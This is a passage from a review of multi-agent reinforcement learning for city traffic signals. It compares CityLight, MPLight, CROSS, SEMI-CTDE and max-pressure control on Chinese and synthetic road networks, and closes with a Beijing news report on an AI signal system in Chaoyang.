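Learning without neighbours' data helped little here. On the four road networks in China, MPLight completed practically the same number of trips as the fixed-time plan at best and 10% fewer at worst. FRAP did slightly better than the fixed-time plan in Chaoyang and worse in Manhattan and central Beijing. Zeng and colleagues did not run FRAP on the two largest road networks because thousands of separate neural networks needed too much memory.

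CityLight's lead over MPLight shrank as networks grew. It completed 26% more trips with 97 and with 196 signals, 23% more with 885, 21% more with 3,930 and 16% more with 13,952. The lead should have widened if missing information did more harm in larger networks, but thinner traffic in those networks may explain the decline. The two methods also differ in their training algorithm, reward and description of intersections, so the lead doesn't isolate the effect of using neighbours' data. CityLight completed only 1.3% fewer trips when the neighbours' queues were removed from its reward alone.

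CityLight's own results may also flatter it, since it lost to max-pressure control in the later VLALight tests.

A simple rule can fail when road layouts vary, as the max-pressure results show. Ordinary max-pressure completed only 2,492 trips in Jinan, against 33,681 for the fixed-time plan. Long roads hold more cars than short ones, so they usually had the highest pressure and kept the green while traffic on short roads stood still. Dividing the number of cars by the length of the road raised the total to 33,367. An agent on a regular grid would not face this problem, because the roads there are the same length.

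### Does one policy suit every intersection?

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether intersections with three phases should have a different network from those with four. Vehicles completed more trips with one network for both types than with two separate ones, by 5.2% in Chaoyang, 2.9% in central Beijing, 2.2% in Jinan and 0.6% in Beijing. The advantage of pooling shrinks as each group gets more experience of its own. With a decision every 15 seconds, the 13,952 agents in Beijing produce more than 3 million records in one simulated hour.

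This differs from CoLight's result in Jinan and Hangzhou, where sharing weights made performance worse. The results probably differ because CityLight's agents, like Unicorn's, receive a description of their intersection.

Shared weights also let agents trained on a small network control a large one. With CityLight agents trained on Chaoyang's 97 signals, vehicles completed 19,648 trips in central Beijing, which has nine times as many signals. That is 9% fewer trips than with agents trained there, but more than with max-pressure or any of the other learning methods. If part of that small loss comes from differences in streets and traffic, the number of agents probably matters little in itself.

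Training time also stayed manageable. CityLight needed about 7 hours for Chaoyang and 14 for the whole of Beijing. One reason is that more agents produce more experience per simulated hour, so CityLight collected only 4 episodes before each update in Beijing, compared with 60 in Chaoyang.

Rezaali and colleagues propose a compromise in SEMI-CTDE, their regional design from December 2025. Agents share weights only within a region, and regions exchange no messages in operation, so a bigger city adds regions without making the learning problem in each one harder. They report that both versions consistently outperformed rule-based and fully decentralised controllers in light and heavy traffic.

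Zeng and colleagues found the reverse. When they split Jinan and Beijing into halves and quarters with separate weights, performance fell as the number of parts rose. Both results can be right, since Zeng and colleagues cut the map along straight lines, whereas Rezaali and colleagues group intersections whose congestion is closely linked. The gain Rezaali and colleagues found may also come from the regional summary each agent receives rather than from separate weights.

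CROSS, from March 2026, adds six small expert networks to a single shared policy to make it more flexible. Another network picks the two most suitable experts for each traffic situation. Each agent observes only the lanes at its own intersection, and its reward counts only its own queues. Apart from sharing weights and observing outgoing lanes, the agents are independent learners.

Chen and colleagues trained CROSS on three synthetic grids at once. On a 5×5 grid, the average completed trip took 344 seconds under CROSS, 391 under the coordinated method Unicorn, and 817 under max-pressure control. On the 4×4 avenue grid, completed trips averaged 290 seconds under Unicorn and 312 under CROSS, but CROSS was ahead on all three grids by a measure that also counts unfinished trips.

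They then ran the trained policy on five real traffic datasets from Jinan and Hangzhou without any further training. CROSS beat the other learners on four of the five and practically tied with one of them on the fifth, but max-pressure control beat it on all five, with trips under CROSS taking 7% to 10% longer. The experts did help on the synthetic grids, where removing them made trips clearly longer. A learned policy can be fitted too closely to the traffic it was trained on, a problem max-pressure avoids because it isn't trained.

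The largest network in the CROSS paper had 25 signals, although the paper presents CROSS as a method for large-scale control. The Jinan and Hangzhou networks are also small grids, and Zeng and colleagues consider them too regular to represent real cities. The results therefore give evidence about new traffic patterns, but very little about larger networks or unusual junctions.

### Linked signals in Beijing

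Real systems of this kind are still smaller than the simulated ones. In August 2026, Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) reported that 62 intersections in Chaoyang had been using an AI control system since June. A manager at Qianfang Technology, which installed the system, described five cooperating programs that coordinate the signals, diagnose problems, optimise the timing, carry out the plans and evaluate the results. The system uses navigation data and roadside video, and it adjusts upstream and downstream signals together so that traffic enters a busy road in batches. Outside rush hour, a round trip through 58 signals on Chaoyang Road now involves seven or eight stops instead of 18 or 19. According to the newspaper, average delay at the main intersections fell by at least 15%, and stops on main roads fell by 25.2%. It attributes these figures only to "monitoring" without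 saying who did it, so they are best treated as the operator's own. The article does not mention a comparison with unlinked signals or state whether the programs learn by trial and error, so the figures do not test independent learning.
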